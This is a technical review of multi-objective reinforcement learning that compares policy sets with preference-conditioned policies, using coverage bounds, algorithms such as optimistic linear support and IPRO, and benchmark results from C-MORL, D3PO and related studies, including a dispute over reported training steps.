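In the toy problem, a user with $w=0.5$ does best with the policy that returns (7,7) but gets the policy for $w'=0.8$, which returns (10,1). The loss is at most the dot product of the difference in weights, (−0.3,0.3), and the difference in returns, (−3,6), which is 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.7. The true loss is 7 − 5.5 = 1.5. The remaining 1.2 is what the user at 0.8 would lose by getting the (7,7) policy. In general, the bound is the sum of what the two users would lose by swapping policies.

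$\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{w})$ is unknown until a policy is trained for $\mathbf{w}$, but if the best return vectors never differ by more than $R$ on any objective, the loss is at most $R$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the user's weights and the trained ones. In the toy problem, $R$ is 9. With a trained preference at every 0.1, each user's $w$ is within 0.05 of a trained one, so the differences in the two weights sum to at most 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.9. The same bound holds when choosing from the whole set, because the selection rule never picks a policy worse than the nearest preference's.

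The bound shrinks faster if the best return vector changes gradually with the preference. Both factors then get smaller as the trained preferences get closer together, so halving the spacing cuts the bound to about a quarter.

### Many preferences, few policies

For $n$ objectives, a grid of preference vectors with spacing $1/k$ has

$$\binom{k+n-1}{n-1}$$

points. With a spacing of 0.1, that is 11 for two objectives, 66 for three and 43,758 for nine. On a two-objective robot task, Liu and colleagues gave each initial policy about 170,000 training steps. At that rate, training a policy for every point of the nine-objective grid would take more than 7 billion steps.

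Most of those runs may well be redundant. In the toy problem, the 11 grid preferences lead to only three policies: four preferences lead to right-right, three to straight and four to left-left. The number of policies needed depends on the number of corners in the set of achievable return vectors, because a weighted sum always has a best solution at a corner. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for agents that minimise their average cost per step.

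A problem can have an enormous Pareto front with very few corners. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) repeat an example in which $N$ decisions produce $2^N$ different return vectors of the form $(x,\,2^N-1-x)$. This happens, for instance, if the agent chooses which objective gets 1 point at the first decision, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on. All of these vectors are Pareto-optimal, and 20 decisions produce more than a million of them.

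Michailidis and colleagues use the example to show how quickly a Pareto front can become too large to store. But all these points lie on a straight line, so one of its two ends is best for any weighted sum, and two policies are enough. The other policies matter only to users whose utility is not a weighted sum, such as someone who needs at least 300,000 points on objective 1 and then wants as many as possible on objective 2.

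At the other extreme, every user may need a slightly different policy. Suppose the Pareto front is a quarter circle centred on the origin. No finite set contains the best policy for every user, but six policies spaced evenly along the curve keep every user within 1.3% of the best achievable utility, and eleven within 0.4%.

Coverage sets are not unique, and constructing a minimal one is difficult, according to the survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019).

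### Choosing the next preference to train

Optimistic linear support avoids the grid by using the results so far to choose each new training preference. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, build on this algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Train one policy for each objective alone.
2. Find the corner weights, which are the preferences where the best policy in the set changes from one to another.
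3. At each corner weight, calculate the highest utility that an undiscovered policy could have without contradicting the results so far.
4. Train a policy at the corner weight where this optimistic utility exceeds the set's current utility by the most.
5. Add the new policy if it improves the set, and repeat until no gap remains or the largest gap is small enough.

For two objectives, the straight-line limit used earlier to bound gaps in a set gives the optimistic utility. For more objectives, a linear program computes it by finding the highest utility a return vector could have at the corner weight without exceeding the best known utility at any trained preference.

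| Training run | Preference | Result | Largest possible loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $w=0$ and $w=1$ | (1,10) and (10,1) | 4.5, at $w=1/2$ |
| 3 | $w=1/2$ | (7,7) | 1, at $w=1/3$ and $w=2/3$ |
| 4 | $w=1/3$ | Nothing better than 7 | 1, at $w=2/3$ |
| 5 | $w=2/3$ | Nothing better than 7 | 0 |

After five runs, the set for the toy problem is provably complete. The last two runs found no new routes and only confirmed this. A grid of 11 preferences would have found the same three routes but would not have ruled out a loss of 0.2 at $w=1/3$.

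The algorithm needs to check only corner weights because the loss is always largest at one of them. Within the range of preferences where one stored policy is the best in the set, that policy's utility is linear in the weights and the best achievable utility is convex. The difference between them is therefore convex and is largest at a corner of the range. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) states the resulting test, which is that a set is a convex coverage set if it contains an optimal policy for each of its corner weights.

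If each run only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best utility, the algorithm still converges to a set that is complete to within $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ is usually unknown for a neural network. The number of corner weights can also grow steeply with the number of objectives, and listing them all may take longer than training.

### Guarantees about the whole front

Users whose utility isn't a weighted sum may need results that optimistic linear support doesn't search for. Some algorithms are therefore designed to find the entire front. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* presents one that follows the edges from corner to corner. The paper gives an example in which the corners alone don't determine the shape of the front, because they don't show which of the connecting edges belong to it.

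Each move takes a manageable amount of work. In the average-cost setting, a corner has at most $|X|(|U|-1)$ Pareto-optimal neighbours, where $|X|$ is the number of states and $|U|$ the number of actions. With 100 states and five actions, that is at most 400 neighbours, compared with $5^{100}$ policies that always take the same action in the same state. To get a result between two neighbouring corners, the agent has to randomise in only one state. The total work still depends on the number of corners, and the method only works on problems small enough to solve exactly.

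IPRO, the algorithm that rules out parts of the objective space one search at a time, can stop once every undiscovered Pareto-optimal result is within a chosen tolerance $\tau$ of a stored one on every objective. Because weights sum to one, no user with a weighted-sum utility then loses more than $\tau$. Röpke and colleagues prove that this takes at most

$$\prod_j N_j-\prod_j (N_j-1)$$

searches, where $N_j$ is the range of objective $j$ divided by $\tau$ and rounded up. If the tolerance is a tenth of each range, the limit is 19 searches for two objectives, 271 for three and about 613 million for nine. This is a worst case, and the toy problem needed only three searches after the two runs that maximised each objective. But Michailidis and colleagues also report that IPRO's performance gets worse as the number of objectives increases.

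The guarantee also requires more training data. IPRO learns one policy per search, whereas its competitors learn many at once. Röpke and colleagues found that IPRO usually needed more samples than those methods. On Minecart, a task about mining two kinds of ore while saving fuel, its worst-case utility loss was still falling at 10 million steps.

They also measured each method's error, meaning how far its final set was from the best results any method had found. In a treasure-hunting game whose front has concave regions, IPRO's error was zero with two of its three solvers, compared with 5.2 for GPI-LS, which chooses training preferences by a form of linear support, and 28.6 for Envelope Q-learning. Minecart's front is convex, so weighted sums can find all its corners. GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning both had an error of 0.42 there, while IPRO's ranged from 0.54 to 1.11 depending on the solver.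 The neural solvers sometimes missed policies that existed.

### How many policies C-MORL needed

Liu and colleagues tested how much a set loses when it can hold only a few policies. They used C-MORL, which starts from a few trained policies and extends them into the gaps, and limited it to 20, 50, 100 or 200 stored policies.

| Task (number of objectives) | Hypervolume, 20 policies | Hypervolume, largest set | Expected utility, 20 policies | Expected utility, largest set |
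|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper (2) | 1.39 × 10⁵ | 1.39 × 10⁵ | 255 | 256 |
| One-legged hopper (3) | 2.03 × 10⁷ | 2.29 × 10⁷ | 172 | 180 |
| Four-legged robot (3) | 3.52 × 10⁷ | 4.09 × 10⁷ | 248 | 257 |
| Fruit-Tree (6) | 2.34 × 10⁴ | 3.67 × 10⁴ | 6.14 | 6.53 |
| Heating a building (9) | 7.64 × 10³¹ | 7.93 × 10³¹ | 3,500 | 3,520 |

On the two-objective hopper, 20 policies already matched the larger sets. Additional policies made the front denser, improving sparsity from 268 to 33, but users gained almost nothing. Fruit-Tree needed far more policies because it is a binary tree, like the one in the Envelope Q-learning test, and a small set has to leave out many useful leaves. Even there, hypervolume overstates the benefit to users, since it rose by 57% between 20 and 200 policies while expected utility rose by 6%.

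In what looks like the best result for policy sets, 50 policies did as well as 200 on a nine-objective problem, but the test included only preferences for one or two objectives. Liu and colleagues used a spacing of 0.5 to test tasks with six or nine objectives. With nine, this gives 45 test preferences, of which nine put all the weight on one objective and 36 divide it equally between two. The problem's preference grid has 43,758 points. The test therefore can't show how many policies people with more balanced preferences would need.

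The Fruit-Tree test has 21 preferences for the same reason, so the selection rule selected at most 21 of the 200 stored policies. Storing only those policies would have given the same score, but choosing them would have required knowing the test preferences in advance.

### Where a conditioned policy gets its practice

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) trains one conditioned policy to make robots and animated characters follow recorded motions. The policy takes weights for seven reward terms, such as the accuracy of the feet and the smoothness of the movement. Each training episode uses a new weight vector drawn uniformly from all possible ones.

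Uniform sampling sounds thorough, but with many objectives it produces mostly balanced preferences. The chance that a particular objective gets a weight above $x$ is

$$(1-x)^{n-1}$$

If training preferences are drawn uniformly from weights that sum to one, one draw in ten gives the first objective a weight above 0.9 when there are two objectives. With seven objectives, it is one in a million, and with nine, one in a hundred million. Even a weight above 0.5 on a given objective comes up in one of 64 draws with seven objectives. Users with such strong priorities depend almost entirely on what the network learned from more balanced preferences.

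This also affects the nine-objective building test. All 45 of its preferences give zero weight to at least seven objectives, so a method that samples preferences uniformly will almost never have trained near them. A different sampling distribution could fix this, but it would leave less training for other preferences. A policy set avoids the problem at the extremes with only nine training runs, one for each objective alone.

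### Training time

C-MORL extends each selected policy once for every objective. With $n$ objectives, $N$ selected policies and $K$ extension steps in total, the running time is $O(nKN)$ if the time per step is bounded. With $K=100$ and $N=6$, the product $nKN$ is 1,800 steps for the three-objective robots and 5,400 for the nine-objective building.

PG-MORL, the method that predicts which further training would improve the front most, must solve a selection problem before each round. Liu and colleagues give the computational complexity of an exact solution as $O(KN^{n-2})$, where $n$ is the number of objectives. With $N=6$, going from three objectives to nine would multiply the computation by $6^6$, or 46,656.

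The two formulas are hard to compare directly because C-MORL's counts training steps, while PG-MORL's counts steps in a calculation that decides what to train. C-MORL's formula also treats $K$ and $N$ as fixed. If covering the front takes more steps or more selected policies as objectives are added, the training needed for good coverage grows faster than linearly with the number of objectives.

Liu and colleagues varied $N$ on the three-objective four-legged robot. Expected utility was 259 with 6 selected policies, 265 with 12 and 263 with 18. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On the two-objective hopper, they held the training budget at 1.5 million steps and varied the number of initial policies. Expected utility was 253 with three initial policies, 255 with six and 247 with eleven. With more initial policies, the set starts with better coverage, but each policy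 gets less training. Doubling the budget with six initial policies raised expected utility from 255 to 263.

Liu and colleagues stopped any method that took more than 100 hours on the nine-objective building. PG-MORL, GPI-LS and MORL/D, another method that maintains many policies, exceeded the limit. Two conditioned methods, CAPQL and Q-Pensieve, finished in time, as did C-MORL.

A conditioned network can still take a long time to train. Ambadkar and colleagues allowed five days for the same task, and PreCo, a conditioned method, timed out along with PG-MORL and MORL/D. PreCo solves a quadratic program at every update to reconcile the objectives' gradients. C-MORL finished in both studies, although it trains a set of policies. Extra calculations, such as PG-MORL's selection problem and PreCo's quadratic program, seem to explain the timeouts better than the choice between one policy and many.

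Sets also have an advantage in elapsed time, because their policies can train in parallel on different processors. Parallel training doesn't reduce the total amount of experience needed, and Ambadkar and colleagues argue that C-MORL's published step counts leave out part of that experience.

### Memory and measurement

Ambadkar and colleagues compared the size of their conditioned policy, D3PO, with the sizes of C-MORL's sets, which they capped at 200 networks. The last column is each set's total size divided by the size of a single network.

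| Task (number of objectives) | D3PO parameters | C-MORL parameters | Networks in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (2) | 10,632 | 1,361,052 | 132 |
| Hopper (3) | 10,825 | 2,062,200 | 200 |
| Four-legged robot (2) | 23,314 | 3,770,852 | 164 |
| Four-legged robot (3) | 23,507 | 735,776 | 32 |
| Humanoid (2) | 55,588 | 1,326,408 | 24 |
| Building (9) | 16,887 | 3,043,000 | 200 |

D3PO is between 24 and 190 times smaller, and the ratio is close to the number of networks in the set because one conditioned network is barely larger than one ordinary network. Even the largest set takes up only 14.4 megabytes. On the two-objective hopper, the buffer study suggests that 20 networks would be enough, reducing the set to about 0.8 megabytes. Memory becomes a serious problem only with much larger networks. At four bytes per parameter, a network with a billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes, and 200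 of them need 800 gigabytes.

D3PO also produced more than 2,000 distinct Pareto-optimal results on the building task, far more than the capped set could hold. But having so many results adds little if neighbouring ones are worth nearly the same to every user.

D3PO serves any preference with a constant amount of computation, which Ambadkar and colleagues count as a further advantage, but this saves very little in practice. Even with 200 policies and nine objectives, the selection rule needs fewer multiplications than a network of this size needs to choose a single action, and it runs only when the preference changes.

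Measuring the policies is likely to take more effort than selecting among them. If each of 200 policies needs ten test episodes of 1,000 steps, the total is 2 million steps, more than the 1.5 million that Liu and colleagues allowed for training on the two-objective robots. Halving the random error in the measurements takes four times as many episodes. A conditioned policy can be used without these measurements, but testing it properly could take even more steps, because good performance at one preference doesn't guarantee good performance at another.

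The measurements are valid only for the conditions in which they were made. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues note that controllers trained in simulation often behave differently on a real robot, where smoothness usually needs a much higher weight. Choosing a policy by its return vector from simulation could therefore easily give the wrong one for the hardware. Remeasuring 20 policies on the robot, with ten episodes each, would take 200 runs. Returns can also depend on the motion the robot has to follow, so a policy set for many motions would need a return vector for each combination of policy and motion.

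### When the preference changes mid-task

A conditioned policy can respond to new weights at its next action. Ambadkar and colleagues built a demonstration in which a user moves sliders to change the weights while a simulated robot is running. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues tuned the seven weights by hand after training, using different values at different points in a motion. This let physical robots perform highly dynamic movements without retraining. They also trained a second, high-level policy that adjusts the weights automatically for the current task.

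Changing the weights mid-task takes the policy somewhat outside its training. AMOR keeps the weights fixed during each training episode, so when they change, the robot may be in a position it would rarely have reached under the new weights. Success on one set of motions therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth change on others.

With a policy set, the system can run the selection rule again and switch networks, but the stored return vectors describe the whole task from its start. Suppose an agent in the toy problem has already moved left for a user with $w=0.9$, who now changes to $w=0.1$. The selection rule picks right-right for its stored utility of 9.1, which the agent can no longer reach. A second left would give (10,1), with a utility of 1.9, and a right would give (2,2), with a utility of 2. The right-right policy may also have no sensible action here, because it never moves left first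 and so was probably trained little on what to do afterwards.

For a robot that walks continuously, an outdated return vector matters less, since most of the reward lies ahead. Switching networks can still be a problem, because two separately trained policies may move the legs in different rhythms. The agent could choose better between policies mid-task if the set stored a prediction of each policy's return from every state, not just from the start. The successor features that Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva use are such predictions, and multiplying them by the new weights gives each policy's value from the agent's current state.

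## What do experiments comparing the two designs show?

Two direct comparisons of the designs contradict each other. In tests by Liu and colleagues, their policy-set method, C-MORL, gave users higher expected utility than any conditioned policy in the comparison on all ten tasks. In tests by Ambadkar and colleagues, their conditioned policy, D3PO, beat C-MORL on all eight tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from how much training experience C-MORL had. The usual scores can also fail to show when a user receives a dominated result, which is the failure that matters most here.

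### Dominated results that never reach the score

Liu and colleagues score a conditioned policy by running it once for each test preference. They use all the results to calculate expected utility but discard the dominated ones before calculating hypervolume and sparsity. Hypervolume therefore doesn't measure how many users get a dominated result.

Suppose a conditioned policy for the toy problem is tested on 100 users with different preferences. It takes the best route for the users at $w=0$, $w=0.5$ and $w=1$, and gives the other 97 users (2,2). Discarding dominated results leaves only the three good ones, so the hypervolume is 55, the same as for a perfect policy. Expected utility is also perfect, at 8, if the formula assumes that each user gets the best result in the set, but the average utility users actually receive is 2.2.

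Scoring by hypervolume can also work against conditioned policies. A policy set's hypervolume includes every stored policy, up to 200 for C-MORL, while a conditioned policy contributes at most one result per test preference. Fruit-Tree, the six-objective binary tree, had only 21 test preferences. C-MORL's hypervolume there was 3.67 × 10⁴, and that of Envelope Q-learning, a conditioned method, was 3.66 × 10⁴. When C-MORL could store only 20 policies, about as many as Envelope Q-learning had results, its hypervolume dropped to 2.34 × 10⁴. Users still got practically the same utility from both methods (6.14 with the smaller C-MORL set and 6.15 with Envelope Q-learning).

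### Agents that ignore the user

De las Heras Molins and colleagues showed that an agent can score well without responding to preferences at all. They used Tetris, a version of Snake with many snakes, and a MOBA (a battle game between two teams of five). On each game they trained three agents: a version of PPO conditioned on preferences, the same algorithm without the preference input, and ordinary PPO with a single total reward. The last two behave the same way for every user. The researchers trained 30 copies of each agent, kept the best ones and ran the conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced preferences.

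To measure whether the conditioned agent obeyed its weights, they used Spearman's rank correlation. For each objective $d$, they ranked the 30 runs by the weight on that objective and again by the return on it, then compared the two rankings:

$$\rho^d=\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(R(W^d),R(V^d)\big)}{\sigma_{R(W^d)}\;\sigma_{R(V^d)}}$$

Here $R$ replaces each value with its rank. A result of 1 means more weight always brought a higher return, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means more weight always brought a lower return.

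| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary PPO | Hypervolume, conditioned | Expected utility, ordinary PPO | Expected utility, conditioned | Rank correlations of the conditioned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.330 | 0.365 | 2.31 | 1.69 | Avoiding death 0.52, experience points 0.74, destroying towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.168 | 1.021 | 1.99 | 1.97 | Food −0.16, corpses −0.66, avoiding death 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.127 | 0.428 | 5.68 | 5.82 | Clearing several lines 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |

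Ordinary PPO beat the conditioned agent on both standard measures in the MOBA and Snake. Cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the returns with the direction of the weights, was 0.783 for both in Snake. The more detailed rank correlations show that the conditioned agent's behavior followed all three weights in Tetris, but that the weight on towers had almost no effect in the MOBA. In Snake, the agent ate fewer corpses when the weight on eating them was higher, which de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect is a problem of reward design. A corpse adds 0.01 to the reward and a collision subtracts 1, so even a user who puts 90% of the weight on corpses and 5% on avoiding death gains 0.009 from a corpse and loses 0.05 in a collision. That could explain a weak response to the corpse weight, but not why the agent ate fewer corpses as the weight increased.

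Flaws in the measures only partly explain the high scores of ordinary PPO, which served users better than the conditioned agent in the MOBA even though it ignored their preferences. With the scaling used in the study, the largest possible hypervolume is 1.1³, or 1.331. Ordinary PPO reached 1.330 in the MOBA, so it came close to the best recorded return on all three objectives at once. A team that plays well dies less, gains more experience and destroys more towers, so users have little to trade off. In Tetris the objectives conflict more, and the conditioned agent had over three times the hypervolume of ordinary PPO.

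Adding the preference input to the algorithm raised its expected utility by 2% in Tetris, 3% in the MOBA and 12% in Snake, so the input didn't cause the conditioned agent's low scores.

Rank correlation can also score a poor policy above a perfect one. In the toy problem, the conditioned policy that was trained at $w=0.2$ and $w=0.8$, and returned (3.75,3.75) at $w=0.5$, has a rank correlation of about 0.99 on each objective because its returns change steadily with the weights. A perfect policy gets only about 0.94 because it has three distinct results, so many users tie. Yet users of the first policy receive 6.8 on average, less than the 7 they would get from an agent that always goes straight.

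### Counting the dominated results

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a more direct approach in *GraphAllocBench*, where a policy divides a simulated city's resources among competing demands. They report the share of a policy's results that none of its other results dominates. They also report an ordering score, which measures whether the return on an objective rises as its weight increases from 0 to 1. The score is the rank correlation between the returns and the same returns in sorted order, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relationship. This comparison keeps ties from lowering a perfect policy's score.

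The experiments tested four conditioned methods on 16 problems, with five seeds each. The results show how far the measures can diverge. The hypervolume column gives the share of the best possible hypervolume.

| Problem | Method | Hypervolume | Undominated results | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | Pareto Set Learning (PSL) | 0.99 | 22% | 0.98 |
| 3a | PSL | 0.58 | 16% | 0.81 |
| 5c | PSL | 0.92 | 27% | 0.65 |
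| 5c | PCPL-PPO, the study's own method | 0.90 | 86% | 0.92 |
| 3b | PD-MORL | 0.01 | 63% | 0.84 |

On problem 4a, PSL found almost the entire front, but 78% of its results were dominated by others it had produced. On 5c, two methods with nearly equal hypervolume differed by a factor of three in their share of undominated results. A high share doesn't by itself mean that the results are good. In the last row, most of PD-MORL's results on 3b were undominated only because its other results were just as poor.

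Some of the dominated results may not have reduced users' utility. Problems 3a and 4a have five objectives, so many evenly spaced preference vectors give at least one objective zero weight. With a spacing of 0.1, for example, 875 of the 1,001 vectors do. A result that is worse only on a zero-weight objective counts as dominated, even though the user loses no utility.

Other dominated results are clearly harmful. In problem 1c, one objective earns nothing until the city has produced more than five units of something. An agent asked for a compromise may produce three or four units, which earns nothing and uses up resources that could have gone to the other objective. This is the same failure as in the toy problem, where blending two good behaviours gave a bad one. Jiang and colleagues found many results of this kind from PCPL-PPO on problem 1c, where no method reached 30% of the best possible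 hypervolume.

The benchmark also provides some evidence against the objection that conditioned policies scale badly. On a simple family of problems, PCPL-PPO's performance stayed fairly stable as the number of objectives rose from 5 to 20, and its ordering score with 20 was 0.89. These problems were much easier than most, because each objective depended on its own product and always rose with it. Jiang and colleagues didn't test any policy sets, so their results show how often conditioned policies fail but not whether a set would do better.

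### C-MORL's results

Liu and colleagues compared the two designs, and their most direct evidence comes from testing Q-Pensieve on the three-objective four-legged robot. Most of Q-Pensieve's results there were dominated by other results of its own. Zero weights can't explain all of the dominated results, because only 30 of the 66 test preferences contain a zero weight.

The scores on this task show how hypervolume understates the problem. Q-Pensieve's hypervolume was 7% below C-MORL's, but its expected utility, which includes the users with dominated results, was 15% lower. However, Q-Pensieve's scores varied a lot between runs, and the comparison covers only one method on one task.

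The next table gives expected utility on all ten tasks. It lists GPI-LS as a policy-set method, as Ambadkar and colleagues do. However, de las Heras Molins and colleagues cite the work that introduced GPI-LS as an example of conditioned training.

| Task (number of objectives) | Best conditioned method | Best other policy-set method | C-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper (2) | 228 | 234 | 256 |
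| One-legged hopper (3) | 153 | 168 | 180 |
| Four-legged robot (2) | 314 | 428 | 429 |
| Four-legged robot (3) | 218 | 241 | 257 |
| Humanoid (2) | 475 | 432 | 478 |
| Heating a building (3) | 9,600 | 9,500 | 10,200 |
| Heating a building (9) | 3,460 | Timed out | 3,500 |
| Minecart (3) | −0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Lunar lander (4) | −28.4 | 18.1 | 23.5 |
| Fruit-Tree (6) | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.53 |

C-MORL came first on every task except Minecart, where GPI-LS was slightly ahead. That difference is well within the variation between runs, as are C-MORL's leads on the humanoid and on the two-objective four-legged robot. C-MORL also had the highest hypervolume on all ten tasks.

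The evidence for policy sets is much weaker without C-MORL, so it supports that method more than policy sets in general. On the seven robot and building tasks, the best conditioned method beat the other policy-set methods on two, lost on four, and was the only one of these methods to finish on the remaining task.

Liu and colleagues report that C-MORL achieves up to 35% more hypervolume than earlier methods, but this figure is also too generous. It matches C-MORL's gain over GPI-LS on the three-objective hopper task, where they scored 2.29 × 10⁷ and 1.70 × 10⁷. MORL/D, another policy-set method, scored 1.94 × 10⁷ on the same task, which reduces the gain to 18%.

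### How new were the test preferences?

The tests with two to four objectives covered unseen preferences well. With three objectives, C-MORL started from six trained preferences and was tested on 66. With four objectives, it started from four trained preferences and was tested on 286. So nearly all the test preferences were new, though they lay between trained ones.

With six or nine objectives, the test preferences were spaced 0.5 apart, so they included only users who care about one objective or about two equally. Fruit-Tree, which has six objectives, had 21 such preferences, and C-MORL started from 21 initial policies. Liu and colleagues space their training preferences evenly, and 0.5 is the only even spacing that gives 21 preferences for six objectives. C-MORL therefore almost certainly trained on every test preference, so its lead on Fruit-Tree, 6.53 against 6.15, isn't evidence of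 how well it serves unseen ones.

On the nine-objective building task, C-MORL started from nine policies, most likely one trained for each objective alone. If so, the other 36 test preferences were new to it, but each was an equal mixture of two it had trained on. By contrast, a conditioned policy trained on uniformly drawn preferences has rarely seen any like the test preferences.

The C-MORL and D3PO experiments don't show which design better serves users whose preferences are far from any seen in training, because neither withheld a whole region of preferences during training. Yuan and colleagues did withhold such a region, using recorded data.

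### One network against a set

Ambadkar and colleagues reran C-MORL with the same total number of environment steps as D3PO (5 million on the robot and building tasks and 2 million on the two tasks with discrete actions). The table compares D3PO with this rerun and with Liu and colleagues' published scores. Expected utility is safer to compare between papers because hypervolume also depends on the reference point.

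| Task (number of objectives) | Hypervolume: D3PO | Hypervolume: C-MORL rerun | Hypervolume: C-MORL published | Expected utility: D3PO | Expected utility: C-MORL rerun | Expected utility: C-MORL published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (2) | 1.35 × 10⁵ | 1.18 × 10⁵ | 1.39 × 10⁵ | 248 | 231 | 256 |
| Hopper (3) | 2.20 × 10⁷ | 1.62 × 10⁷ | 2.29 × 10⁷ | 176 | 151 | 180 |
| Four-legged robot (2) | 2.88 × 10⁵ | 0.59 × 10⁵ | 3.13 × 10⁵ | 398 | 134 | 429 |
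| Four-legged robot (3) | 3.65 × 10⁷ | 0.99 × 10⁷ | 4.09 × 10⁷ | 222 | 109 | 257 |
| Humanoid (2) | 4.03 × 10⁵ | 2.08 × 10⁵ | 3.43 × 10⁵ | 556 | 354 | 478 |
| Building (9) | 7.77 × 10³¹ | 6.38 × 10³¹ | 7.93 × 10³¹ | 3,500 | 3,440 | 3,500 |

D3PO beats the C-MORL rerun on every task, with three times its expected utility on the two-objective four-legged robot. Compared with C-MORL's published scores, D3PO is clearly better only on the humanoid. It ties in expected utility on the building task and is behind on the other four. So which design looks better depends on whether the rerun or the published scores are right.

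### The dispute over steps

C-MORL's published budgets were 1.5 million steps for two objectives, 2 million for three and 2.5 million for nine. According to Ambadkar and colleagues, C-MORL and PG-MORL run six to eight parallel processes that each use the whole budget, and the published figures count only one of them. If so, C-MORL used 9 to 12 million steps on the two-objective robot tasks and 15 to 20 million on the nine-objective building task, and the conditioned methods it beat would have trained on far fewer steps.

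The published description of C-MORL doesn't settle the matter. Liu and colleagues calculate the total as

$$\text{steps}=B\times(M+N\times n)$$

where $B$ is the number of steps per batch, $M$ the number of initial policies, $N$ the number of policies selected for extension and $n$ the number of objectives. For the two-objective hopper, they list $B=512$, $M=6$ and $N=5$. This gives 8,192 steps, not 1.5 million, so the formula lacks a factor of about 183. That factor could be the number of batches per policy, in which case the total may be complete. The formula has no term for parallel processes, so it can't show whether the total includes them.

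The rerun scores give some indirect support to the charge that the published count was incomplete. If the count was complete, Ambadkar and colleagues gave C-MORL more than three times the original experience on the two-objective four-legged robot but got less than a third of the original utility, which would be very strange. If the count left out six to eight processes, the rerun had only about half the original experience, so a lower score would be expected.

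Even so, halving the experience may not explain the whole drop, since expected utility fell by only 10% on the two-objective hopper. Another possible cause is the simulator, since Ambadkar and colleagues say the published C-MORL results come from an older version of the robot tasks. That is also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues give the four-legged robot 27 state variables in one place and 105 in another, and 105 is the number Ambadkar and colleagues give for the newer version.

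Whatever the correct count, policy sets trained with PPO need a lot of experience. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that C-MORL uses samples relatively inefficiently. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of multi-policy methods in general, most of which train a population of policies at once. In a fast simulator, 10 million steps may be practical, and the published scores would then fairly represent what C-MORL can achieve. The comparison with equal steps matters more on a physical machine.

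### Matching numbers in the two papers

Ambadkar and colleagues state that all methods in the D3PO comparison had the same number of steps, but several of their baseline results are identical to those in the C-MORL paper, including the standard deviations. The matching results are those for CAPQL on the two-objective hopper, the two-objective four-legged robot and the building, PG-MORL on the same two robots, and GPI-LS on the lunar lander. New runs with a different number of steps would almost never reproduce all these figures exactly.

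Ambadkar and colleagues left GPI-LS out of their table for the robot and building tasks because it didn't finish within five days. Their results for PreCo, a different method, closely match the GPI-LS results that Liu and colleagues had published. Each cell gives hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity, without the powers of ten.

| Task (number of objectives) | GPI-LS in the C-MORL paper | PreCo in the D3PO paper |
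|---|---|---|
| Hopper (2) | 1.19 ± 0.10, 2.33 ± 0.10, 0.49 ± 0.37 | Identical |
| Hopper (3) | 1.70 ± 0.29, 1.62 ± 0.10, 0.74 ± 1.22 | Identical |
| Humanoid (2) | 1.98 ± 0.02, 3.67 ± 0.02, 0.00 ± 0.00 | Identical |
| Four-legged robot (2) | 3.10 ± 0.25, 4.28 ± 0.19, 3.61 ± 2.13 | 1.17 ± 0.25, 2.14 ± 0.19, 3.61 ± 2.13 |
| Four-legged robot (3) | 0.55 ± 0.81, 2.41 ± 0.20, 1.96 ± 0.79 | 0.55 ± 0.81, 1.20 ± 0.20, 1.96 ± 0.79 |

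On the four-legged robots, the standard deviations and sparsity are the same, but expected utility is half as high. The papers don't explain this. Until someone does, D3PO's lead over PreCo, and over CAPQL and PG-MORL on the tasks with matching numbers, shouldn't count as a comparison with equal steps. The main comparison, with C-MORL, doesn't have this problem because C-MORL's results differ from the published ones on every task.

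The sparsity figures are also unreliable evidence. Ambadkar and colleagues take a sparsity of 0.00 on the humanoid task as a sign that a method has collapsed to a single result. But those figures are in units of 10,000 and rounded to two decimals, and D3PO's value, 0.003, would also round to 0.00. In the C-MORL paper, CAPQL had a sparsity of 0.00 on this task but an expected utility of 475, close to C-MORL's 478.

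No reply from Liu and colleagues and no independent replication of either comparison seems to have appeared.

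## Can the two designs be combined?

A conditioned policy shares what it learns across preferences, and a policy set allows a choice among policies based on their measured results. Several methods are designed to combine these advantages, and the simplest needs no new training.

### Measuring a conditioned policy before using it

Once a conditioned policy has finished training, the system can run it on a grid of preference vectors, store the return vector for each and drop the dominated results. When a user arrives, the selection rule picks from this list just as it would from a policy set:

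$$\mathbf{z}^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{z}\,\in\,\text{grid}}\;\mathbf{w}^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{V}}(\mathbf{z})$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the user's preference vector, $\mathbf{z}$ is the network's input vector, and $\hat{\mathbf{V}}(\mathbf{z})$ is the measured result. $\mathbf{z}$ can differ from $\mathbf{w}$. For example, if an input of 0.7 gives the best result for a user whose weight is 0.6, the network receives 0.7. The system needs only one network and a table of numbers, so it still saves memory.

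How much this helps depends on what is wrong with the network. One network described earlier produced all three good routes of the toy problem but swapped the two extremes, so its users averaged 4. Selecting from its measured results raises that to 8, the best possible. Selection only partly repairs the network trained at $w=0.2$ and $w=0.8$, which returned (3.75,3.75) at $w=0.5$. Every user then gets right-right or left-left, which raises the average from 6.8 to 7.75 and cuts the loss at $w=0.5$ from 3.25 to 1.5. But no user can get (7,7), because no input makes this network go straight.

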